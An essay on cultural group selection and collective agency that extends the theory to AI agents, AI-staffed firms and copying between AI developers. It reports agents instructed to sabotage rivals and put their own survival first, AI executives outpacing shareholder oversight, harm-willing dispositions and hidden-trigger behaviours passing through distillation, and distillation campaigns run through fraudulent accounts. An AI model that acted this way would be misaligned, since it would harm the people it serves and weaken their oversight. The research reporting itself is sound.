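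Sober and Wilson used a looser definition, under which any trait that evolves in response to selection between groups is a group adaptation. Altruism could then qualify even while free-riders were undermining it. The looser definition helps explain why a trait became common, while the strict one is for determining whether one can predict what a group will be like by working out what would be best for it. *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis* adds that the six links can be understood in two ways, with different implications for group adaptation.

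The case for human groups as collective agents is stronger if the test is applied to norms instead of genes. Punishment and conformity can make a group nearly uniform, the cultural equivalent of a clone. In Mesoudi's model of punishment, defection cannot spread when everyone in every group cooperates, but neither can cooperation spread when everyone defects, even though every group could do better by cooperating. Uniform groups with self-enforcing norms therefore satisfy the same four links, and fail the same two, as groups with suppressed competition.

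The difficulty disappears if a whole group of cooperators arrives from elsewhere. Twyman and Gardner introduce new types of colony fully formed in this way, and suggest that the same change might restore the two links that fail in the original proof. A norm could therefore be a group adaptation in something close to the strict sense if nearly everyone in each group follows and enforces it. It is doubtful that this happens often. F_ST for norms was only 0.215 even between the two most different peoples in Handley and Mathew's Kenyan survey.

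Gardner and Grafen also argued that policing is a cause of group adaptation rather than an example of it, because a group can have adaptations only after something has suppressed competition inside it. Honeybee workers police one another because of their own genetic interests, which need not match those of the colony. By the same reasoning, punishment in human groups needs an explanation that does not presuppose a well-adapted group, such as the punishers' own advantage or a slight tendency to conform. This applies most clearly to the first punishers, because once a group has largely suppressed competition, later improvements to its courts could spread because they help the group.

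### A human transition

Several times in the history of life, organisms that once reproduced alone have become parts of something larger that reproduces as a whole. Single cells became animals, and solitary insects became colonies. Biologists call this an evolutionary transition in individuality. Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues (2023), in *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, note that human cooperation, like that of cells in a body, involves division of labour, communication and dependence on others for survival and reproduction.

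Researchers have disagreed about how far human societies have gone toward becoming collective agents. Some think the invention of institutions completed this transition. Stephen Stearns suggested that humans had stalled partway, because migration keeps groups genetically alike and trade makes them depend on one another. Waring and Wood (2025), in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, argue that the transition is still under way and that it was a mistake to look for genetic group selection, because cultural groups can stay distinct after the genetic differences between them have gone.

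Their argument begins with speed. They compare genes and culture using the breeder's equation,

Δ*Z* = *h*²*S*/*G*

where Δ*Z* is the change in a trait per year and *h*² is the share of variation that people inherit or learn from others. *S* measures how far those who pass the trait on differ from the average, and *G* is the time between acquiring a trait and passing it on. If *h*² and *S* are the same, a custom that people pass on after one year changes 25 times as fast as a gene that they pass on after 25 years. Culture therefore tends to solve a problem before genes can, and gradually takes over from them. Waring and Wood add that culture tends to produce adaptations of groups, so a shift from genes to culture is also a shift from individuals to groups.

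They propose two measures of how far the shift has gone. The first is the part of people's traits that culture explains, as a proportion of what culture and genes explain together. The other is

*T*ω = variance in fitness between groups / total variance in fitness

which is F_ST calculated for fitness instead of a trait. If it approached 1, a person's success would depend almost entirely on which group they belonged to.

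This measure has the same weakness as the Price equation. For the herds of fast and slow deer described earlier, *T*ω would be 36%, although no deer gains anything from its herd. Two identical societies, one in a fertile valley and the other in a desert, would also give a high figure. As with the deer, a proper test would look at what happens to those who move from one group to the other.

The step from culture to groups is also weaker than the step from genes to culture. Fast learning helps groups coordinate, but it equally helps individuals copy free-riders who prosper. Waring and Wood's best historical evidence is that early farmers were less healthy than foragers, yet farming states spread across most of the world. This fits the idea that groups can succeed at their members' expense. But poor health does not mean low fitness, and if farmers had more surviving children than foragers, farming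 could have spread without reducing individuals' reproductive success.

Dinah Davison and Richard Michod (2023) looked for a transition much further back, between the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees and the makers of the first stone hand axes. Michod had studied how single-celled algae evolved into many-celled ones, and they found most of the same steps in early humans, including cooperation, ways of limiting conflict, and division of labour, but not the reproductive specialization of a queen and her workers. They therefore assigned fitness to groups of traditions instead of groups of people. To hunt large game, people needed traditions for obtaining stone, making tools and processing meat, and many of these traditions were of little use without the others. On this view, the hunting system survives and spreads as a whole.

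*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025) objects that traditions are things people do, so they correspond to an animal's traits rather than to the animal, and are not individuals of any kind. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* argues that fitness is well defined only when influence runs one way, from parent to offspring. If two colleagues keep revising a theory in response to each other, neither has inherited it from the other, and no one can count the theory's descendants. This problem is serious for traditions that people revise together, but less so over the long periods that interested Davison and Michod, because the living learn from the dead but cannot influence them.

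### Growth without offspring

The biologist Daniel McShea (2023) gave four reasons for doubting that societies have become individuals. People belong to many overlapping groups, which do not nest inside one another as cells do inside a body. People specialize mostly through behaviour, so a soldier can go back to farming. The parts of larger organisms tend to become simpler than their free-living ancestors, but humans show little sign of this. The fourth reason matters most for cultural group selection because it concerns how societies succeed.

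Selection can favour something because it lasts, because it grows or because it reproduces. A stand of aspen, for example, can replace slower-growing neighbours by sending up new stems across a hillside. McShea argued that only reproduction builds complex adaptations, and that human societies mostly persist or grow. If an empire expands from one province to ten under the same laws, it still has only one version of them. If it instead produced ten daughter states, each with slightly different laws, the best of them could produce the next ten, and improvements could accumulate.

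McShea called his judgement impressionistic because nobody had compared how often societies and organisms reproduce. Some of the missing data come from New Guinea, where clans split and found new clans. But at the pace Soltis and colleagues estimated, only 10 or 20 beneficial traits could have spread one after another since farming began, far fewer than the changes that produced an eye or a wing.

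Henrich suggested that several norms could spread at once if neighbours copied them separately. This helps explain how institutions become complex, but it also weakens the comparison between societies and organisms, because norms can spread this way without any society reproducing. A society might, for example, take its inheritance rules from one neighbour and its courts from another.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny (2024) criticised cultural group selection along similar lines. Forager communities compete with only a few others and last a long time, which should make selection among them slow, yet foragers adapted quickly to new conditions. A defender could reply that communities also succeed by growing and attracting newcomers. Sterelny regards this as growth, which does not in itself make a community fitter, just as a large tree is not fitter merely because it has more cells.

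Sterelny thought it even harder to say which groups compete. Forager bands of a few dozen people live and act together, but people move between them so often that there is little variation between bands for selection to act on. Groups defined by a shared language differ more from one another but seldom act as a unit. In the Kenyan results, too, norms differed more between peoples than between clans of one people. Settled villages have firmer boundaries than bands, so this problem is less severe for them, although goods and ideas moved freely between even the earliest permanent settlements.

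*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* combines these objections. It argues that biologists can explain a transition in individuality because they have strict conditions for one, chiefly that the larger unit reproduces independently, and that anyone who loosens these conditions to include human societies loses the explanation. The article discusses Yohay Carmel, who thinks that societies are undergoing such a transition and expects their control over their members to increase. It cites contrary evidence from David Graeber and David Wengrow that some of the earliest cities, in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, were complex without much control from above. It warns that people may stop resisting a loss of freedom if they believe it is a natural result of complexity.

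These critics argue convincingly that societies are not individuals in the sense that animals and ant colonies are. Their case against cultural group selection is weaker, because a norm can become more common just because the groups that hold it grow, last or attract imitators, and nobody disputes that some do. Growth alone cannot easily produce an elaborate institution through many rounds of trial and error, but people can do some of the designing themselves. Lewens (2024), in *Cultural Selection*, argues that selection is not necessary to explain why cultural practices are well adapted, and that explanations should leave room for human agency.

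### What a collective agent needs

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent as something that has beliefs about its surroundings, has goals, and acts on those beliefs to achieve its goals. These conditions do not depend on ancestry, and a group can meet them without being conscious and without any mysterious force beyond its members. But the group's beliefs must be reasonably consistent, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose three officers command an army and agree that it should attack if and only if the enemy is weak and the road is open.

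| | Is the enemy weak? | Is the road open? | Should the army attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second officer | Yes | No | No |
| Third officer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each officer's are consistent. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When questions are connected in this way, no procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts every consistent combination of members' opinions, counts all members equally, and decides every question by the same rule, based only on members' opinions on that question.

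To be consistent, a group therefore has to give up one of these conditions. The officers could vote on the enemy and the road and let those answers decide whether to attack. The army would then attack, even though two of the three officers think it should not. Or they could notice the contradiction and discuss the matter again. In either case, a count of the officers' views on attacking is not enough to determine the army's view. This is List and Pettit's main reason for treating some groups as agents in their own right.

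Selection between groups is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of agency. Three officers who agree on a procedure can command a collective agent the same day, even if it has no history of competition. A stand of genetically identical aspen can satisfy all six of Gardner and Grafen's links, yet it has no beliefs. Their "agent" is a mathematical device for predicting the effects of selection, and its goal is a description of what selection favours.

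Human groups, too, can have traits produced by selection without being agents. If Handley and Mathew are right, competition between peoples helped produce the Turkana norm against stealing from other Turkana. But the Turkana have no central government, so the elders who negotiate peace with a neighbouring people cannot commit everyone else to it. The Turkana as a whole are therefore not a collective agent, though a council of elders or a raiding party may be one for a time.

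Competition could still make collective agents more common. An army that can combine its scouts' reports and change its plans will often beat one that cannot, and defeated peoples may copy the winner's command structure. Turchin and colleagues found that governments became more specialized after iron and cavalry arrived, which is consistent with this, though rulers may also have reorganized on purpose.

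Competition between groups does not by itself determine a collective agent's goals. States that aim at their own survival may be common partly because states that neglected it have disappeared. But members can also give a group a goal that selection between groups would not favour. For example, several countries can form an alliance to win one war and agree to dissolve it afterwards.

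## Competing AI teams and AI-staffed firms, 2025–2026

Researchers can build a group of AI agents, let it compete and replace it within a short experiment, whereas a clan can last for generations before it fails. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, repeatedly chooses what to do next. Several research teams have used these agents to study cooperation under competition, but most of their experiments lack some part of cultural group selection, usually inheritance or selection between whole groups.

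### Two teams of three

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) adapted the 2024 study that combined repeated interaction with group competition. Six agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other got nothing. The instructions labeled the choices "action_a" and "action_b" so that the word "cooperate" would not influence the models.

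Tonini and Galke ran three kinds of tournament, each five times with each of three small open models. All six agents in a tournament used the same model. In the first kind, every agent met all five others and had the goal of the highest personal score. In the second, the agents formed two teams of three, met only members of the other team, and had the goal of the highest team score. In the third, they met both teammates and rivals and had both goals. The table shows how often agents cooperated, with the figure for first meetings in brackets.

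| Model | Repeated play | Team competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% (27%) | 23% (26%) | 32% (39%) |
| Phi4 | 21% (29%) | 13% (29%) | 43% (43%) |
| Cogito | 50% (61%) | 59% (71%) | 55% (65%) |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most in the combined tournament, mainly because they cooperated with teammates. Cogito cooperated most under team competition alone. Tonini and Galke suspect Cogito understood the game less well, because it gave worse answers to questions about each match.

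The instructions explain much of this result. If two teammates cooperate, their team gets 6 points. If one defects, it gets 5, and if both defect, it gets 2. An agent trying to raise its team's score should therefore cooperate with a teammate whatever the teammate does, so there is no longer a dilemma. In the tournament with team competition alone, agents had no teammates to cooperate with. Tonini and Galke hid the opponent's identity in the first round, but even first meetings are not cleanly comparable, because two of an agent's five opponents in the combined tournament were teammates.

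The experiment also involved no selection. The models did not change, losing teams did not disappear, and winning teams left no successors. Tonini and Galke did not report which teams won. Like the Paris experiment with rival pairs, theirs shows how players respond to instructions and incentives.

### Selection among individual agents

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, included selection and inheritance. They gave 20 copies of the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly different written instructions and had them solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. In one market, agents were fined 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, there were no fines, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, it was replaced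 by a new one with a reworded copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents.

Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% where the market charged agents for mistakes, and fell from 37% to 10% where it charged them for words. Agents that wrote less skipped the intermediate steps and got the arithmetic wrong. The agents did not know how the market paid them, so they could not have been deliberately pursuing profit. Selection produced a trait that nobody wanted, but it acted on individual agents that did not belong to groups.

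In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) found that selection among individuals can also damage a group. They tested five commercial models in a game where six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe may destroy whatever the players have kept. Within a group, players who contribute less end up with more, unless the catastrophe occurs.

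Huynh and colleagues ran 1,500 games with mixed groups of models and used the payoffs to calculate which models would spread if players copied those who earned more. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, groups selected this way reached the target in 47% of games, while groups of randomly chosen models reached it in 76%. In larger populations randomly sorted into groups, a model that contributed exactly its fair share won at moderate and high risk.

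*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 people who each use an AI assistant and tend to copy the set-ups of more successful users. Each set-up combined one of three models with either a selfish or a collective attitude, and the assistants played three social dilemmas. In groups of 4, total payoffs reached 57% to 91% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. In groups of 64, they reached 4% to 23%, and most users had selfish assistants.

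Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains why small groups did better, because chance more often fills a small group with cooperators, though no user ever copied a whole group. Group selection can be only part of the explanation. Hamilton showed in 1975 that unconditional altruism declines when groups form at random, and in one of these games a contributor in a group of four gets back only half of what it gives. Many of the strategies cooperated only if enough others had done so in the previous round, so repeated interaction probably mattered too.

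### Selection among groups

A 2026 experiment by Luis Celiktemel and colleagues seems to come closest to cultural group selection. Huynh and colleagues report that in it, agents' instructions evolved towards defection under individual selection but stayed cooperative under group selection.

Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, selected rulebooks for whole societies. Each society had six agents in two teams, who gathered materials for building projects for 40 turns. Every ten turns, the simulation eliminated the agent that had contributed least. A society's score was

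0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × share of agents surviving − 0.2 × conflict

with a minimum of zero. Since four of the six agents always had to go, the highest possible score was 0.6. A language model rewrote the more successful rulebooks over 30 rounds, in three populations of ten that occasionally exchanged their best ones.

The winning rulebook averaged 0.556, compared with 0.332 for a rulebook that another AI model had written in one attempt and 0.249 for three general rules to be helpful, harmless and honest. The winning rules required agents to deliver materials immediately and not to attack unless attacked. Agents following them spent 0.9% of their actions on communication, while agents under the three general rules spent 62.2%.

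Kumar and colleagues selected norms by the success of the societies that held them, and the norms passed to new societies almost intact. But the societies never competed with one another, and the researchers defined success. The language model also based its proposed changes on records of each society's behaviour, which is closer to deliberate design than to random variation.

A follow-up, *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026), compared evolved rules with rules that agents proposed and voted on. One test was a public goods game in which the common pool grew by half before the players shared it. Under the evolved rules, everyone was to contribute all 10 tokens and pay to punish anyone who did not. These rules scored 0.472, compared with 0.376 for the agents' own rules and 0.336 for no rules. In 30 runs, the voting agents never proposed paying to punish others, although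 one of their rules set a 5% penalty for low contributions.

Niranjani and colleagues then changed the game so that the pool shrank by a quarter, which made contributing wasteful. The evolved rules still required full contributions and now did worst, at 0.477, compared with 0.536 for the rules the agents voted for themselves and 0.513 for no rules. The voters had an advantage because they could see the new conditions, while nobody evolved new rules for the other group. The result still illustrates how selection can leave a group with an enforced norm that is no longer useful.

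### Companies that can copy themselves

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considered selection on a much larger scale in his essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He imagined companies in which AI systems as capable as people do all the work, including management. He was only 25% sure that the essay roughly described how such companies would operate.

Patel drew on a puzzle from the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why the descendants of one exceptionally efficient company have not replaced all the others. Gwern answered that companies vary and face selection but cannot replicate themselves, because they consist of people. A company that opens a new branch cannot send copies of the employees who made the old one successful. Smaldino saw the same problem with passing on specialists.

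A hypothetical example shows why accurate copying matters. Suppose companies with a useful practice leave 1.2 successors for every one that other companies leave. If all the successors keep the practice, it spreads from 10% to 90% of companies in about 24 generations. If a fifth of them lose it, each company with the practice leaves only 0.96 successors that still have it, so the practice dies out even though it helps every company that uses it.

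An AI-staffed company could avoid this loss. Patel suggested that it could copy its best engineer thousands of times, or copy a whole team whose members work well together. Copies of one chief executive could replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers. If a new company started with the same models, instructions, records and division of labour as its parent company, it would inherit nearly all of the parent's traits. This would answer McShea's objection that human societies mostly grow or persist without reproducing.

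Companies would also have to remain different from one another. If they all rented the same few models, they would differ mainly in their instructions, tools and private data. Such differences can still matter a lot, as they did between Pilgrim and colleagues' two markets. Patel expected data and specialized knowledge to become a company's main advantage, because rivals could easily obtain equally skilled workers. How long the differences lasted would depend partly on how easily rivals could copy one another.

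Markets already make some companies grow and others fail, but selection also requires many competitors. Patel considered whether the first fully automated company might take over the economy, since it could copy any service it would otherwise buy. He thought this was not inevitable, because a company that grew too large might lose touch with what customers wanted. If one company did take over, selection would have no rival companies to act on. The company might instead give more money and computing power to its more successful departments, but its managers would decide what counted as success.

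### Whether copies share aims

Selection between companies would be most effective if they had little internal conflict. Patel argued that copies of a single manager would all pursue the same plan, whereas ordinary employees often put their own interests first. Such a staff would be close to Gardner and Grafen's clonal groups. Some evidence supports Patel's view. When all six players in Huynh and colleagues' game were copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, nearly all of them contributed exactly their fair share, and they reached the target every time.

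But six copies of another model, Qwen3-235B, reached it in only 2% of games. They usually contributed for nine rounds, then nearly all gave nothing in the last. This may have been a shared bad habit rather than a conflict of aims, since they stopped just as often when their contribution was needed as when it was not. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, also found that successive generations of agents ended up defecting against one another, even though all of them used GPT-4o.

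Kumar and colleagues' societies provide the clearest case of conflict between copies of the same model. When agents were instructed to sabotage the other team and put their own survival first, none survived to the end. This shows that agents using the same model do not necessarily have the same aims. It does not show that copies naturally become enemies, because the agents were instructed to behave this way. A company could accidentally create a milder conflict by giving its sales and legal departments separate targets.

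Selection within the company could also create conflict. Copies of a model start identical, but their instructions and memories can differ. If a company kept the instructions of the agents with the best individual results, it would favour agents that took credit for others' work or left the difficult tasks to them. If it copied whole teams based on their joint results, it would avoid this, at least within each team. Copies are easier to unite than human employees, but whether they share aims depends on how the company instructs and rewards them.

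### Nations that rely on AI

Nations fit the theory's conditions less well. They differ in lasting ways, but there are only about 200 of them, they seldom disappear, and they rarely found new nations that resemble them. AI could make some of their institutions easier to inherit. For example, one government could give another a working copy of its automated tax office. But ministries, parties, businesses and voters would still have conflicting aims, even if they all used the same model.

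*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) models a choice that nations might face. People in the model use AI either to complement their own abilities or to substitute for them. Substitution benefits individuals more in the short term but reduces variation within the group, which slows the group's progress later. In a single mixed population, substitution wins. If the population is divided into groups, those that begin with complementary use can eventually do better, and complementary use can spread, but only if it becomes common within a group soon enough for the group to benefit.

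This result comes from a model, not from data on real nations, and selection among nations would probably be too slow to have this effect. If complementary use made a nation's economy grow one percentage point faster each year than its rivals' economies, it would take about 70 years to double relative to theirs, and AI would have changed many times by then. Governments could copy a successful policy much sooner, but they would have to recognize why it had succeeded.

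### Chosen goals and selected goals

Even if AI-staffed companies met all the theory's conditions, their goals need not come from selection. Kumar and colleagues set the goal by choosing a score, and selection produced rules that achieved it. An owner who wanted profit and copied the most profitable teams would be doing much the same. Governments can also set an automated agency's goals by law.

Competition could still determine which of these chosen goals survived. Suppose half the owners in an industry tell their companies to spend a tenth of their revenue on helping the poor, and the other half tell theirs only to grow. Every company does as its owner asks, but if the generous ones lose customers and close, growth will become the more common goal. A government could prevent this by requiring all the companies to contribute the same share.

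Selection can also produce behaviour that conflicts with the owner's goal, as it did when Pilgrim and colleagues' agents had to pay for words. An owner who noticed the conflict could change the instructions or the payments. Patel expected this kind of oversight to become harder, because AI executives would know almost everything about the company while shareholders would know no more than they do now.

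## Copying between AI developers and lost variation, 2024–2026

Competition between AI-staffed companies can spread a norm only while some companies have it and others lack it. Imitation can help the norm spread, as in Boyd and Richerson's 2002 model. But if every company copies a practice before anyone knows how well it works, the companies' later successes and failures cannot favour that practice over an alternative.

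Suppose ten companies let their AI agents spend money without human approval, ten require approval, and spending without approval doubles a company's yearly risk of failure from 10% to 20%. After five years, about seven of the first ten and four of the others will have failed, so requiring approval will be more common among the survivors. But suppose the cautious companies stop requiring approval after four months because the market leader does not require it. By then, fewer than one failure is expected in each group. All the remaining companies then run the higher risk, and competition between them cannot make the safer practice more common because none of them still follows it.

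How quickly developers can safely copy a practice depends on how long it takes to evaluate. A developer can test a model's programming skill in a day, so rivals who copy the skill months later already know that it works. It may take years to find out whether giving AI agents more freedom was wise.

### Rival companies with the same model

Suppose two companies staff their sales departments with copies of one model, which admits mistakes to customers 70% of the time. F_ST for this disposition is zero, because the AI workers are as alike across the companies as within them. Whichever company wins, its AI workers will admit 70% of their mistakes. If one company's instructions raise the figure to 90% and the other's lower it to 50%, F_ST is 0.19, and competition can affect how common honesty is. Competition then selects among instructions, since the model is the same in both companies. The companies'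 data, internal rules and division of labour can also differ.

The supplier can still change the model's own dispositions, but a new version reaches every customer at once. Selection on those dispositions would therefore have to act among the few suppliers.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated companies that use AI to rank job applicants. Each company interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 companies ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all 20 used one model, 75% would get none, because every company would choose the same people. When each company picked a model at random from a varied set, about 20% got none. Using different models therefore made the companies' choices less alike, but still far from independent. Some of this agreement is desirable, since any competent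 ranking should favour good applicants.

### How quickly developers copy one another

The most direct evidence of copying between developers concerns distillation, training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but some also distil their rivals'. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributed more than 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba alone.

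That same month, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling U.S. companies' AI models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes distillation as the core of the six companies' AI development. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, published before the advisory, argued that a lack of data drives some Chinese developers to distil, but certainly not all.

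Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, also thought distillation was becoming less important. In Lambert's account, a rival's outputs mainly help start a model's reasoning, and a growing share of the gains comes later, from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the company Zyphra, makes the same point and adds that Zyphra distils too, because paying people for data is much more expensive.

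Lambert and the agencies disagree about Moonshot's Kimi K3. Lambert thought Claude Fable 5 had appeared too late to influence it, but the agencies later wrote that Moonshot had extracted significant Fable 5 data to train it. The number of exchanges is good evidence that developers try to copy one another on a large scale, but not of how much their models improved as a result, a question in which Anthropic has a commercial interest.

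Developers can also invite copying by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then run an exact copy or modify it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models on the website Hugging Face and finds significant resemblance within families. This kind of copying is much closer to inheritance with small changes than imitation between human companies is.

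The research organization Epoch AI estimated that, since January 2026, these open-weight models have trailed the best closed models, whose weights are secret, by an average of four months, up from three in its earlier estimate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives longer lags for some skills, with six to seven months for hacking and about seven for reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide, because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

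A short lag does not prove copying. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a developer with less computing power to keep up: inventing better methods, replicating the leaders' methods, and using the leaders' models, for example to generate training data. Only the first can take a follower past the leaders. Whatever its cause, the lag roughly limits how long a lead in skill lasts. Such a lead lasts months, and a large developer usually takes much longer to fail, so selection through failure has little time to act on it.

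### How alike the models are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) compared different models' answers to open-ended requests. Software turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. Average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 71% to 82%.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two answers to the same request will look similar. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still exceeded the original study's main threshold for similarity. The original study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so the objection explains only part of the similarity. In their own test, 15 models produced 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5% compared time to a river. But rewording the request reliably produced more varied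 answers, which suggests that companies using the same model could make it behave differently by giving it different instructions.

Schaeffer and colleagues also complained that the original study had not compared the models with people. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models with people in 13 languages, using about three human answers to each request.

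| Two answers to the same request | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From one model, asked twice | 0.857 |
| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

These figures give a rough equivalent of F_ST. If variation is 1 minus similarity, it is 0.143 within a model and 0.250 between two models, so about 43% of it lies between models (1 − 0.143/0.250). This is far more than the 8% for survey answers in neighbouring countries, largely because each model's outputs are so similar to one another. In absolute terms, two models differ less than two people do. The 43% also reflects wording and length, which have little to do with norms, and the smallest models added spurious variety by producing gibberish in some languages.

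Models also make similar mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Counting providers may therefore overstate how diverse a set of models is (*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, 2026).

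None of this establishes that developers copied one another. Models trained on much the same text may converge independently, and many will give the same wrong answer when a question has one that seems especially plausible. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that conclusions about excessive agreement can change drastically with the baseline and the set of models compared. The safest conclusion is that a market with several suppliers has more variety than a market with one, but less than we would expect from the number of suppliers.

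### What copying leaves behind

Skills and norms are not always copied together. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested whether a model that learns skills from another also acquires its attitude to harm. They trained two versions of the same teacher model, one more willing to risk harm to people to achieve a goal. They then had both teachers answer ordinary science questions and trained smaller student models on the correct answers, none of which involved harmful requests.

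The students then took a test in which they managed an operation and chose between its goal and people's safety. One student avoided harm 59% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher, and 31% after learning from the other. About 2% of the positions in the text, often ordinary words, accounted for a substantial part of the difference. A rival could therefore pick up a disposition without wanting or noticing it. The effect was weaker with a second pair of teachers and almost disappeared in one student, so such dispositions do not always transfer.

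Specific safeguards seem to transfer less well. Tang and Yen found no consistent effect on whether students refused harmful requests. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), teachers had learned to refuse whenever a hidden trigger appeared, but students trained on their text inherited little of this behaviour. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks can weaken a student's existing safeguards. These results support Anthropic's claim that its safeguards do not transfer to distilled models. Some of those safeguards, such as checks on users' accounts, are not part of the model.

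Governance is even harder to copy. Rivals cannot tell from a model's answers who at the company can delay a release, or whether anyone ever has. A rival could adopt a published policy word for word and never enforce it. In this respect governance resembles the bookkeeping of the Maine lobster gangs, which outsiders could not see.

Developers could therefore become alike in skill while remaining different in governance, so competition could still select between their forms of governance. But partial copying also gives careless developers an advantage, which recreates the free-rider problem between companies. Suppose one developer spends a tenth of its budget on safeguards, and a rival acquires its best skills within months but spends nothing on them. The careful developer has to recover its spending on safeguards during its short lead, or from customers who value them. If it cannot, competition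 will favour the rival's norms.

### Boundaries that slow copying

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, by Qiankun Zhong and colleagues, also shows what happens when copying slows down. In its model, people use AI either as an aid or as a replacement for their own work. In each generation, or round of learning, everyone tries to match the most skilled person they can learn from. Most fall short, but a few surpass that person and are copied in the next round.

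In the main comparison, using AI as an aid reduces the average shortfall by 20% and the spread of results by 5%, while using it as a replacement halves both. The table applies the model's formulas to a group of 1,000 that starts with a typical shortfall of 5 and a spread of 1. It shows skill relative to the person everyone copied.

| Use of AI | Average learner | Best learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.4 | +2.5 |
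| As an aid | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| As a replacement | −2.2 | +1.2 |

Replacement wins in a single mixed population because of the averages, but it later holds a group back because the best learners set the standard for the next round. Zhong and colleagues simulated separate populations, one starting with 10% of people using AI as an aid and the other with 10% using it as a replacement. The population with the aid overtook the other after 18 generations.

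But individuals choose for themselves, and unless something slows replacement, it has already spread by then. In one run with three groups, the aid became dominant when people had 85% of their contacts within their own group. In a wider set of runs with different settings, the aid spread only when that share was above about 90%, and replacement eventually took over when it was lower.

Zhong and colleagues recommend preserving both the boundaries between organizations and the diversity of AI models. Their simulations support the first recommendation better than the second, because everyone in them uses the same general AI system. The simulation model also lacks strong empirical support, and it includes only the harm that boundaries prevent, although real boundaries would also slow the spread of useful inventions and safeguards.

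### Hanson's argument about cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that human societies have already lost too much variety. He worries about norms and status markers that one person can hardly change alone, such as the prestige attached to having children. He thinks technology and business practices still evolve well because individuals and companies can vary them separately. According to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Hanson believes that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones and then to a single dominant elite culture.

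At the same time, wealth, health and peace have weakened selection, so cultures seldom die out. Activists keep changing norms for reasons mostly unrelated to a society's survival. Hanson concludes that norms are drifting away from those that help a society survive, and he cites falling birth rates as the main symptom. He expects the population to shrink and innovation to nearly stop, until groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish, replace today's dominant culture.

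The claim about variety is difficult to test because nobody surveyed those peasant cultures. Muthukrishna and colleagues found that considerable differences remain, with an F_ST of 0.11 between Indian regions, but their figures don't measure how much has disappeared. Boyd and Richerson reject the forecast about innovation, arguing that universities and other specialized institutions have made progress less dependent on population. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. But Charles Jones wrote that the results of his economic model, which Hanson cites, "are not a forecast".

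*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view this is a problem. If the Amish replace a culture that fails to reproduce, selection is working as it should. Hanson answered that people who value things about their present culture have reason to prevent its replacement, and that the fall of such a global culture would be widely destructive. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the argument a defence of particular values, which stronger selection would not necessarily preserve.

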